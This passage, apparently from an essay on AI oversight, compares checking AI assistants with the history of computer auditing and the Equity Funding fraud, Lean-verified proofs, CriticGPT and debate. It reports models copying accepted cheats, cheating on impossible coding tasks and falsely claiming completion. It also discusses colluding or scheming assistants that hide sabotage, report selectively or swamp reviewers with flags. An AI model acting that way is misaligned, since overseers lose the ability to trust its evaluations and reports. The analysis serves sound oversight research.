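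Vaid's results bear more directly on test records. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the rule 93% of the time when tested on its own, which would have given a tester a badly misleading idea of how it behaves in a team. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So a good record in one setting is weak grounds for trusting a model, or its developer's other models, in a different one.

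The timing of a warning also mattered. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted or rejected, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An assistant that catches a cheat late may therefore have to deal with many agents using it.

### Whether trust has to come first

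Several people who take collusion seriously still think present models give little reason to worry about it. In 2025, Carlsmith considered it "quite unlikely" that current models were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals against their developers. If the first models able to match the best human researchers resemble today's, they may not scheme either. Carlsmith also points out that a model can do useful research through limited, short-term tasks, without a long-term goal that would give it a motive for sabotage.

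Models deceive people, but mostly in ways that don't resemble collusion. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of attempts. Both behaviors make a model's own work look better. Hiding another model's faults would not improve an assistant's score in this way, and if the score depends on finding faults, the assistant is more likely to invent some. On this view, refusing the stronger assistant in the earlier example means missing 40 more faults in every 100 to guard against collusion that nobody has observed in ordinary use.

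The opposing view is that evaluation is the wrong job to delegate first. A later check may catch bad code written by a model, but there may be no further check to catch a dishonest evaluation. An overseer also can't rely on an assistant's verdicts to decide whether to trust that assistant or closely related models, because the verdicts are useful evidence only if the assistant is already trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues add that an overly favourable safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error, so there might be no chance to try again. Seeing no collusion offers only limited reassurance, since successful collusion would go unobserved.

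Carlsmith's argument about automating alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) can help narrow this disagreement. People can judge work by examining it or by examining the process that produced it. To find out whether a physics textbook is accurate, someone can study the physics or find out who wrote and reviewed the book. Most judgements combine the two. A manager's checks may catch accidental bugs but miss those an employee has hidden on purpose. The checks can still be adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. The better people can check the work itself, the less they need to trust whoever did it.

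How much we need to trust an AI to do research therefore depends on the research. Some work aims to improve a number that anyone can measure, while other work resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and mathematics eventually expose many mistakes. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating both kinds, and would even consider using scheming models for experimental work if people could check it very thoroughly and close off the models' other chances to do harm. But Carlsmith thinks that relying on scheming models "should scare us", and that a developer facing that prospect should first look for another plan, such as slowing down.

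Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding which threats matter or developing alignment methods that nobody can test yet. People can judge this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often disagree. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is partly conceptual too, because someone has to judge what many separate test results mean together.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about experimental work too. An AI that runs safety tests has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up each scenario and how to interpret the results, and people may not be able to check all of these choices. The resulting studies may also share errors, so their agreement is less reassuring. Even an overseer who has established that the assistant is not working against them would face these problems and would still have to find out whether it is right.

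## How accountants came to audit with computers

Financial auditors faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1960s, when their clients began keeping accounts on computers. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, for investors and lenders who can't check for themselves. Once the records were on magnetic tape, an auditor needed a computer to read them, and the computer usually belonged to the company being audited.

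### Around, through and with the computer

Take a lender whose accounts show 20,000 loans. Each month, its program calculates the interest on every loan, updates the balances and prints a list with a total. The lender records the total in its accounts as money borrowers owe it.

An auditor can work around the computer by checking its results without examining the program. The auditor picks 100 loans from the printed list, compares each balance with the signed agreement and payment records, and recalculates the interest by hand. Touche Ross's *Computer Controls and Audit, Management Summary Edition* (1973), a manual from one of the large accounting firms, recommends this method as cheap and easy to understand. But it works only if the computer prints enough detail at every stage, and a large system can produce more than people can test by hand, even with statistical sampling.

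Auditing through the computer means testing the program itself. The auditor might feed it invented loans, such as one with a missed payment or one with a number already in use, and check whether it handles them correctly. Touche Ross warns that auditors design such tests around the controls they have read about, while the real failures are the ones nobody expected. The program that processes the test loans may also differ from the one that processes the real loans. The auditor could read the program instead, but the National Bureau of Standards' *Features of Seven Audit Software Packages* (1977) says this was feasible for a program of several hundred instructions and no longer for one with tens of thousands.

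The auditor audits with the computer by copying the tape and running separate software on it. The software can add all 20,000 balances, recalculate the interest on every loan, list loans that share a number, and print letters asking borrowers to confirm what they owe.

| Practice | What the auditor examines | A fault it can expose | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around | Printed lists, and paper records for a sample of loans | A balance that differs from the signed agreement | An error in a loan outside the sample |
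| Through | The client's program | Interest charged twice after a missed payment | A false entry that someone made by hand |
| With | The client's whole file | A file total that differs from the accounts | An invented loan with a complete set of records |

Writers use these terms inconsistently. In *Take My Manual Audit, Please*, Lanza (1998) describes auditors running their own software on a client's data as auditing "through" the computer. Such methods are also called computer-assisted audit techniques.

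### Auditape and its rivals

Before standard audit software existed, auditors who wanted a program often had the client's own programmers write it, according to Touche Ross. A client with something to hide could therefore have written the test meant to find it. The auditor had to check each program and keep control of it from year to year. The programs were also expensive and slow to arrive, and a change in the client's system could make them useless.

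The accounting firm Haskins & Sells built Auditape in 1965 for its own audits. Porter (1969), in *Generalized Computer-Audit Programs*, describes it as a set of ready-made routines that auditors controlled by filling in specification cards. The auditors did not need to know how to program, and the same routines worked on many kinds of records, though only on certain computers. The firm later licensed Auditape to clients and other organisations for $100 to $1,200 a year. By 1977 it had about 600 users, according to the National Bureau of Standards.

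Other large firms developed systems independently during the 1960s. A master's thesis, *A comparative analysis of Haskins and Sells' "Auditape"* (1972), compares Auditape with Peat, Marwick, Mitchell's System 2170 and Alexander Grant's Audassist. Touche Ross had a system called STRATA, whose manual lists as one advantage of such software that "the auditor is in control of the programs at all times".

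In practice, that control was weaker when the software had to run on the client's machine. *Fifty years of IT auditing*, a history in the Dutch journal Compact, describes auditors carrying suitcases full of punch cards to their clients. They had to make sure nobody had tampered with their programs or data. Audit firms also came to depend on their programmers, and a large Dutch firm could have as many as thirty who worked only on annual audits. The National Bureau of Standards warned that auditors who depend on computer specialists lose some of their independence, which may seriously affect the quality of an audit.

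The US General Accounting Office (GAO) audited federal agencies for Congress, including the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages and acquired many homes in the process. According to GAO's *From Auditape to Computer Assisted Audit Techniques* (1976), the number of transactions and documents had limited how much its auditors could examine by hand, so in 1969 they ran Auditape on duplicate tapes of the records of acquired homes.

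By September 1976, the housing agency had acquired about 675,000 small homes and mortgage notes since its founding, according to GAO's *Examination of the Financial Statements of FHA Insurance Operations* (1978). Checking all of them at ten minutes each would take 112,500 hours, a year's work for nearly 70 people. No single audit had to cover them all, but checking even a modest share would have occupied a large team.

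Auditape was incompatible with the agency's computer, so GAO began writing its own software. Its staff analysed the accounting routines in the agency's program and then built them into the audit program. A program that copies the client's routines can find records that the client processed incorrectly, but it will repeat any mistake in the routines themselves, much like an AI judge that shares the blind spots of the model it evaluates. GAO relied on its staff's earlier analysis of the routines to catch such mistakes.

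GAO credits its new techniques with achieving objectives that manual work could not, but many other auditors were slow to adopt them. In 1998, when clients kept much of their data electronically, Lanza reported that auditors generally still printed it out and studied the paper. In the Netherlands, according to *Fifty years of IT auditing*, the use of audit software declined rapidly in the 1990s. Auditors there were relying more on tests of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its records. Auditors could still complete an audit without software, but they examined a smaller share of the records.

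### The fraud at Equity Funding

The best-known argument for auditing with computers came from the scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation of America, which sold life insurance together with mutual fund shares. A customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan, and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The company's own shares rose from $6 in 1964 to $80 in 1969, but the company collapsed in the spring of 1973.

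The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) appointed a committee to decide whether auditing standards had to change. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes two main schemes, which the company ran separately. In one, which apparently began as early as 1964, staff overstated the loans that customers owed the company. By the end of 1972, $61 million of these loans, or 61% of the total, were fictitious.

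In the other scheme, which began in 1969, the company invented insurance policies. It passed most of the risk on its policies to other insurers, an ordinary practice called reinsurance. For each policy, the reinsurer paid the company about 80% of the first year's premium in cash, and in later years the company had to pass the customer's premiums on to the reinsurer. An invented policy with a premium of $100 brought in about $80 at once, but no customer would pay the later premiums. If the company owed the reinsurer $85 the next year, it had to invent policies with premiums totaling about $106 to raise the money. At the end of 1971, about $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious. A year later, it was $2.1 billion of $3.2 billion.

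During the 1972 audit, the company gave its auditors a computer-generated list of the individual loans. There were far too few genuine loans to reach the total in the accounts, so staff had listed them repeatedly until the list matched it. To hide the repetition, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number.

A sample could pass even if the lender in the earlier example had only 10,000 genuine loans and listed each one twice. An auditor who picked 100 of the 20,000 lines and asked for the files would receive a genuine file, with a signed promise to repay, for every line. The auditor could detect the duplication only if the sample included both copies of the same loan, and the chance of that is about 22%.

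Even then, the auditor might not notice, because only three digits are visible and about ten genuine loans share each ending. The committee heard that when auditors did pick the same loan twice, staff at Equity Funding produced the file of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged one. If the auditors wanted to write to the borrower on such a duplicate, staff addressed the letter to a colleague or friend, who had instructions on how to reply.

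A computer could have compared every line with every other. This search is trivial if the list includes names or full loan numbers, but even without them, the auditor could search for lines with the same ending and balance. In the example, every line would match another, which would be very unlikely in a genuine list. Lanza describes a similar search for duplicate payments. A client's accounting software may flag a payment only if the supplier, invoice number and amount all match an earlier one, so it misses duplicates with a mistyped invoice number. An auditor can search by supplier, amount and invoice date instead.

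Such a search requires the whole list in computer-readable form, and someone has to choose which fields to compare. It is also much safer to run on records the auditor has copied directly, because a dishonest client who prepares the list and can guess what the auditor will look for can alter the balances slightly so that no two lines match.

An even simpler test, comparing the total of the detailed computer file with the accounts, would have exposed the false loans. Staff had inflated the total in the accounts but had not added matching loans to the file. Grosman (1976), in *How to audit a known fraud*, reports that the accounts for April 1973 showed a loan total of about $108 million, while the file added up to $43 million. Grosman was the Touche Ross partner in charge of the audit that followed the collapse.

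This test would not have worked for the insurance, because the invented policies were in the computer file. *Equity Funding* (Flory and Cooper, 1976) explains that staff had marked them with secret codes, which let special programs leave them out of selected printouts. An auditor with a copy of the file and separate software would have seen all the policies. But the invented ones had records too, so telling them from the real ones required evidence from outside the file, such as a customer's payment or a reply from the policyholder.

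### What the committee made of the computer

The AICPA committee thought "computer-assisted fraud" described Equity Funding more accurately than "computer fraud", the label used in much of the publicity. Staff made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce detailed records that supported some of them. In 1972 they used it to rebuild a whole year of insurance records so that the invented policies appeared gradually instead of all at once. The committee notes that people could have done this by hand, but only with an enormous amount of clerical work.

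The report's fourth chapter describes the customary procedures for auditing each part of the accounts. For the loans, auditors would make their own list, with names and full numbers, and compare its total with the accounts. They would then write to a sample of borrowers. For the insurance, they would trace a sample of policies to the premiums customers had paid. The committee concluded that these procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. Auditors could do the work by hand, and knowledge of computer auditing "was not essential". The committee therefore recommended no new standards for records kept on computers.

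The committee's account suggests that the more important weakness in the Equity Funding audit was accepting a list that the client had prepared, with the names and leading digits missing. An auditor who analysed that list with software could still have asked the wrong question. People often draw the opposite lesson from the case, that auditors with paper and pencil were helpless against a computer.

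The committee's reassurance warrants some caution. Its members were accountants judging their own profession's standards with hindsight, and they did not try to establish what Equity Funding's auditors had done. Two members objected to publishing the report, partly because ongoing court cases might produce new information.

The committee conceded that customary procedures might have failed for some assets, such as debts owed by two foreign companies that Equity Funding secretly controlled. It also thought that auditors might sometimes need to write to life insurance policyholders, which was not then customary. Annual audits had missed the fraud for years, and it came to light only when a former employee talked. In May 1975, a jury convicted three of the accountants involved. The report is good evidence that the available manual methods could have exposed the main schemes, but much weaker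 evidence that an ordinary audit team would have applied them properly.

The scandal did not lead many firms to change their computer auditing quickly either. In November 1973, Flory and Cooper surveyed 500 accounting firms and practitioners and received 105 usable replies. Only 3% had formally changed how they audited computerised accounts because of the case, while 42% reported informal suggestions and comments among staff. The survey came eight months after the fraud became public and well before the committee reported, so some firms may have acted later.

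### Auditing Equity Funding again

Touche Ross took over as auditor in April 1973. Its staff did not know which of the company's remaining employees they could trust, and regulators feared that someone might destroy the computer files. The auditors therefore took control of every file that existed on the day the company entered bankruptcy proceedings, and copied them on request. The company's computer department kept running, but its staff had to ask the auditors for each file they needed.

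The accounts showed $108 million of these loans, but the file contained only $43 million. The auditors knew there was extensive fraud in this area, but some genuine records could also have been missing, so the gap alone was not conclusive. They had to do significant further work to establish that the file was complete and that the company had no other valid loans of this kind.

Investigators had tentatively divided the insurance policies into real and invented ones, using the codes in the file and information from former employees who had taken part in the fraud. Grosman had reason to doubt both sources. The informants were not credible, and someone might have changed the codes in the last days before the fraud was discovered. The auditors decided to write to the holder of every policy. They prepared the letters with a program built on STRATA, which took about a month to plan. The follow-up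 took another two or three months, and about eight people worked on the process.

The replies showed that the tentative division had been largely accurate. Grosman accepts that the complete check might seem unnecessary in retrospect, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The company also needed to know exactly which policies were real to send bills and pay death claims. A sample would have given a good estimate of how many policies were false, but not a full list of which ones.

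Many people with genuine policies did not answer, despite the publicity. Suppose that two-thirds of the policies are invented, 60% of real policyholders reply, and nobody replies for an invented policy. A reply is then strong evidence that a policy exists, but one in six unanswered letters concerns a real policy, so silence is only moderate evidence that a policy is invented.

A reply to a confirmation request is good evidence only if the request reached the right person. For the 1972 audit, the company had claimed that a Chicago bank was holding $24 million of bonds for it. It rented an office in Chicago under a name very similar to the bank's and gave the auditors a confirmation request addressed to that office. The letter was several days late because the auditors had forgotten to post it, and the conspirators feared that the post office had delivered it to the real bank. When it finally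 came, a company officer apparently signed the confirmation and sent it back. The AICPA committee points out that checking the validity of an address was already customary in this procedure.

### Rules for analysing whole ledgers

Auditors can now analyse far more data, and regulators have had to decide what counts as evidence when they do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, calls the use of software to analyse electronic records "technology-assisted analysis". Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) reports that some auditors now apply this analysis to every transaction in an account, though use varies widely between firms. Auditors mainly use it to find where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, but some also rely on it as direct evidence that the figures are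 right.

The regulator was concerned that auditors could run an analysis of this kind and sign off the accounts without enough evidence. The amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate items an analysis has flagged. They also require an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose to achieve each purpose. For example, an analysis that shows which sales look risky does not by itself show that the other sales took place.

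Investigating those items can take a lot of work. If a company has 2 million transactions and a test flags one in 400, someone has to investigate 5,000. At 20 minutes each, that is about a year's work for one person. *Fifty years of IT auditing* describes this workload as a continuing problem and expresses hope that AI will reduce it. The accounting firm KPMG, for instance, has an alliance with MindBridge, whose software uses statistics and machine learning to look for anomalies in financial records.

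Audit firms had the most difficulty with the part of the amendments that covers information from outsiders that reaches the auditor through the client. For example, a bank may send a company an electronic statement, which the company stores and later gives to its auditor. Equity Funding exploited the same weakness on paper when it forged records of securities purchases. The PCAOB (2025) explains in a policy statement that paragraph .10A requires the auditor to understand where such information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must also test either the information or the company's controls over it. The auditor might test the bank statement by obtaining the same statement directly from the bank.

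CAQ (2025), which speaks for audit firms, asked the regulator in July 2025 to delay this paragraph's effective date by a year because members still had questions and some doubted they could comply in time. The policy statement followed in September and repeated the original date. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Policy Statement on Evaluating Reliability of External Electronic Information* (2025), the statement focuses on the testing requirement, where firms had particularly wanted guidance. In October, PCAOB (2025) staff published worked examples.

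The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under them covers its 2026 accounts and will normally finish in early 2027. The PCAOB left out of the amendments questions specific to AI and how a firm should evaluate whether a tool is suitable. The rules therefore cover what auditors do with the results of an analysis in much more detail than how a firm should find out whether an AI tool improves its audits.

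### What AI overseers can take from auditing

Auditors adopted computers because there were too many records for people to check by hand. Auditape and its rivals added, sorted, compared and selected records by fixed rules, so even someone who refuses all AI help could use them. Auditors' experience with these tools is therefore good evidence that reviewers working without AI should use software, but much weaker evidence that they should accept an AI's judgement.

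The precedent is more useful as a guide to how an overseer should obtain and control evidence. Equity Funding's staff prepared a misleading list, then invented documents to match whatever the auditors picked from it. An AI developer might likewise supply an incomplete set of transcripts, even unintentionally. OpenAI's first set for the Hugging Face investigation was incomplete. If the overseer copies the complete logs directly and then chooses the sample, others have fewer chances to influence what it contains. The overseer must still verify that the logs are complete, as Grosman's team did with the loan file.

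Outside confirmation also has a close equivalent in AI oversight. If an AI agent reports that it sent a customer a refund, the overseer can check the payment company's records. These are strong evidence if the agent cannot alter them. If it can, checking them is no better than mailing a confirmation letter to the rented office in Chicago.

In other cases, the overseer has nobody to ask. An auditor can ask a borrower whether a loan exists, and the borrower usually knows. But no outside party can confirm that an AI agent wasn't deliberately underperforming, or that its stated reasoning led it to act. The analogy is therefore much more helpful for checking what an agent did than why it did it.

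The case also shows the danger of dividing responsibility. One Equity Funding company issued the insurance, while another sold it and kept the records of customers' loans. The AICPA committee notes that nobody could trace a premium to its source from the insurer's records alone. If the two companies had separate auditors, one would have had to ask the other to do part of the test. An AI overseer can have the same problem when one team reads transcripts, another tests the model's abilities and an assistant summarises both. Each may do its part well without anyone checking whether the evidence fits together.

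Undivided responsibility is easier to maintain when the person in charge understands the tool. If auditors used a client's program, the committee expected them to test it until they were satisfied that it produced valid data, and to have the training to do so. To test a program that adds up balances, an auditor can run it on a small file and check the answer by hand. The auditor can also state a program's limits in advance. For example, a search for loans with the same ending and balance will miss any duplicate whose balance someone has changed.

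Most AI assistants come with no such description of what they will miss. An assistant may flag one suspicious transcript and pass another like it for reasons that neither its user nor its developer can state. Testing it on known faults can only partly make up for this. Auditors will have the same problem if they replace fixed tests with software trained to detect anomalies. Overseers could avoid much of this problem by using help they can check without trusting the assistant.

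The other large difference is who makes the tool. Haskins & Sells wrote Auditape for its own auditors, and the later packages came from audit firms, software companies and a government agency. People who oversee AI systems often use an assistant built by the company whose model they are evaluating, and sometimes they use that model itself. The closest parallel in auditing is the older practice of having the client's programmers write the audit program. Touche Ross attributes the decline of such custom programs mainly to cost and delay, so auditors didn't abandon the practice purely on principle. But auditors could at least read or test the program before relying on it. An overseer can also test a developer's AI assistant, but can't read it in the same way to find out whether it will overlook certain faults.

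## Help that can be checked without trusting the helper

Help is checkable if a person, or a simple program with fixed rules, can confirm that it is correct without relying on its source. If an assistant claims that some software crashes when it opens an empty file, the overseer can open an empty file and see. The result doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty, so the overseer doesn't need to trust the assistant.

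Some help is much easier to check than other help. Suppose an AI agent has written software that sorts a bank's payments by date, and an assistant helps to review its work:

| Kind of help | Example | How the overseer checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof that the software returns every payment, in order, for any input | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement covers what the bank needs |
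| Failing test | Two payments with the same date, one of which the software drops | Run the software on them | Whether it fails in other ways |
| Quotation with its location | Line 4,210 of the agent's log, where it deleted a backup | Open the log at that line | What the rest of the log contains |
| Critique | An argument that the agent deleted the backup to hide a mistake | Weigh the argument against the log | Whether the overseer has weighed it correctly |
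| Bare verdict | "This run is safe" | Review the whole run again | Everything, until the overseer has done so |

The order is approximate, because a critique that includes a failing test is as easy to check as the test itself. Quotations, in the middle of the table, were the only help that reliably made Jain and colleagues' inexperienced raters more accurate.

### A proof that nobody had read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals 0), which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Instead, he released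 about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

Lean is a language for formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines these as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, and the formal version of that proof took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

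A small program called the kernel checks every formal proof in Lean. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function to a proof of some statement, the kernel checks whether that statement matches A. If it does, perhaps after a calculation such as replacing 2 + 2 with 4, the kernel accepts B. Otherwise it rejects the step. The kernel needs no information about what A means or why anyone would want to prove B.

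People and AI models write proofs in a more convenient form, which other parts of Lean translate into these elementary steps. Those parts can contain mistakes without letting a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. For the same reason, the result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes on a large computer, and another did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

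### What people still have to read

A checker can verify that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines that a reader must examine, including the list of axioms (the proof's starting assumptions) and four closely related theorems. In words, the main statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

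Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since the zeta function is 0 at −2. The exception for 1 is there because of a quirk of Lean. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns one, about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, a statement without the exception would have been false for reasons unrelated to prime numbers. An early version lacked this exception until two mathematicians pointed out the problem.

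These lines also depend on definitions, such as that of the zeta function, from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that experts have checked by hand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published their work on the formal statement, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before Alpöge announced the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded the statement to suit their argument. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was identical to the official one.

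Few theorems have statements this easy to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it fails to exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of that statement, but it could accept a proof of a statement that is accidentally too easy, which would mislead everyone who relied on it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

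Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

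Many people independently did these checks for the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland, at MIT, and Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, each published a record of their own checks, Rubinstein's in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both ran their checks with Claude Code, an assistant from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary review, but it hardly matters here because Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone who distrusts Claude can run them without it.

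### Checking the checker

DeMillo and Lipton list regress among the weaknesses of automated proof, because a program that checks proofs needs checking too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did an outdated version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, both since fixed.

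Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on 30 July that he knew of no case of a second checker catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported that a search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. This shows that the two programs' errors differ enough for the second check to be useful, though the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs and so aren't evidence that a second checker has ever saved mathematicians from accepting a false theorem.

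*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote along with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) tells how Breitner came to supervise that work. Con-leche was the faster of the two checkers whose times Sutherland reported, so an AI from the same family helped to write both the proof and one of the programs that checked it. An AI judge's approval should not be very reassuring in that situation, but con-leche follows fixed rules, and the official kernel has checked the proof of its consistency.

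This doesn't end the regress, because the consistency proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language and then proved that the translation follows the same method. People now need to trust only a small set of public programs that anyone can try to break, and Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

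None of this makes the argument understandable. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one does not yet do. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, his draft was 265 pages long and still rested on 13 unproved hypotheses. An overseer who only needs to know whether a claim is true doesn't need to understand the proof, but one who needs an explanation can't get it from a Lean check, because the check applies only to the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations did not match the written proof it accompanied.

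### Reporting a fault and clearing a case

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to look for mistakes and had reported problems to Vakil.

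A report of a specific fault is useful even from an untrustworthy source, because one example is enough to show that a fault exists. If an assistant identifies a false step on a particular page, an expert can read that page and decide. But if it reports that it found no mistakes in 940 pages, the expert has to read all of them to confirm that there are none. A formal proof avoids this problem by making it possible to check that a property holds in every case, but only for the exact property in its statement.

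The same asymmetry appears in ordinary use. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, including one of his own. He examined all five and found that every mistake was real. Readers learn a great deal about those five papers from this, but very little about the others, where the AI may have missed mistakes.

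It is therefore safer to let an assistant add cases to a reviewer's list than to let it remove them. Suppose the reviewer already plans to read a random sample of transcripts. If a colluding assistant can only add transcripts, the reviewer will still read the whole sample even if the assistant adds nothing. If it can also remove transcripts, it can take out the ones that record sabotage before anyone reads them.

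This argument leaves out the time reviewers need to check the extra findings. In the earlier example, 100 of a million transcripts are harmful and each takes ten minutes to read. Suppose an honest assistant flags 90 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers receive about 10,090 flags, of which only one in 112 is right. Checking them all takes about 1,700 hours and finds 90 harmful transcripts, while reading random transcripts for the same time would find one on average. Even when most flags are wrong, checking them can be well worth the time if the alternative is searching at random.

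Checking flags can use up the time reviewers need for everything else. If they have only 500 hours, they can read 3,000 transcripts, and a hostile assistant could fill all of that time by correctly flagging 3,000 minor faults. Overseers can protect themselves by reserving, say, 100 of the 500 hours for transcripts they choose at random. That preserves 600 independent readings, but with harm this rare, they have only about a 6% chance of including a harmful transcript. A report-only assistant can't make the reserved part of the review worse, but that part may be weak even without interference.

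Overseers can spend less time on false alarms by asking for evidence that is quicker to check. If the assistant had to quote the line where the harm occurred, and a reviewer could judge each flag in one minute, the 10,090 flags would take about 170 hours to review. But an assistant that can't quote such a line might still be right, and strictly requiring one would exclude those cases.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Like the colluding assistant that left out only the sabotage, an assistant could report 19 real bugs in a program and omit the one that lets an attacker in. Checking the 19 would probably make reviewers more confident in the repaired program, but confirmed reports aren't evidence about the parts the assistant didn't mention.

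### CriticGPT and the tools that followed

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models, known as CriticGPT, to critique code so that people could evaluate it more accurately. They used the same kind of human feedback that developers use to train chat models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

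The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code, although the researchers had trained the critics on code. Anyone who doubted a critic's report could look at the specific error it identified.

But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these false reports could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports. The contractors therefore seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false reports, which is easier when the reports can be checked.

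The 63% figure measures which critique people preferred, so it doesn't establish that the critiques were correct. A preference for a fluent objection is weak evidence that the objection is right, given Wen and colleagues' experiments with training on approval. The experienced engineers Trębacz described also found critiques of unfamiliar code hard to check.

Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, went on to help build OpenAI's code reviewer, which still only comments on code. OpenAI made a bigger change in 2026, two years after CriticGPT, with a tool that reviews agents' actions and can approve them to go ahead without anyone looking. Relying on AI to approve actions requires much more trust than using it, as CriticGPT was used, to point out faults for a person to consider.

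### Two assistants that argue

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to get a checkable verdict on a question the overseer can't answer directly. Two AI models defend different answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A human judge then picks the winner, which receives a reward. The hope is that a debater defending a false answer has to make a false claim somewhere, and that its opponent will find it.

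Suppose one debater presents a 1,000-page argument. The opponent says the conclusion is wrong, and the first debater must say what each half of the argument establishes. The opponent picks the half they think contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After ten rounds, the dispute has narrowed to about one page, which the judge can read. The judge never has to assess the other 999, provided the opponent picked the right half each time.

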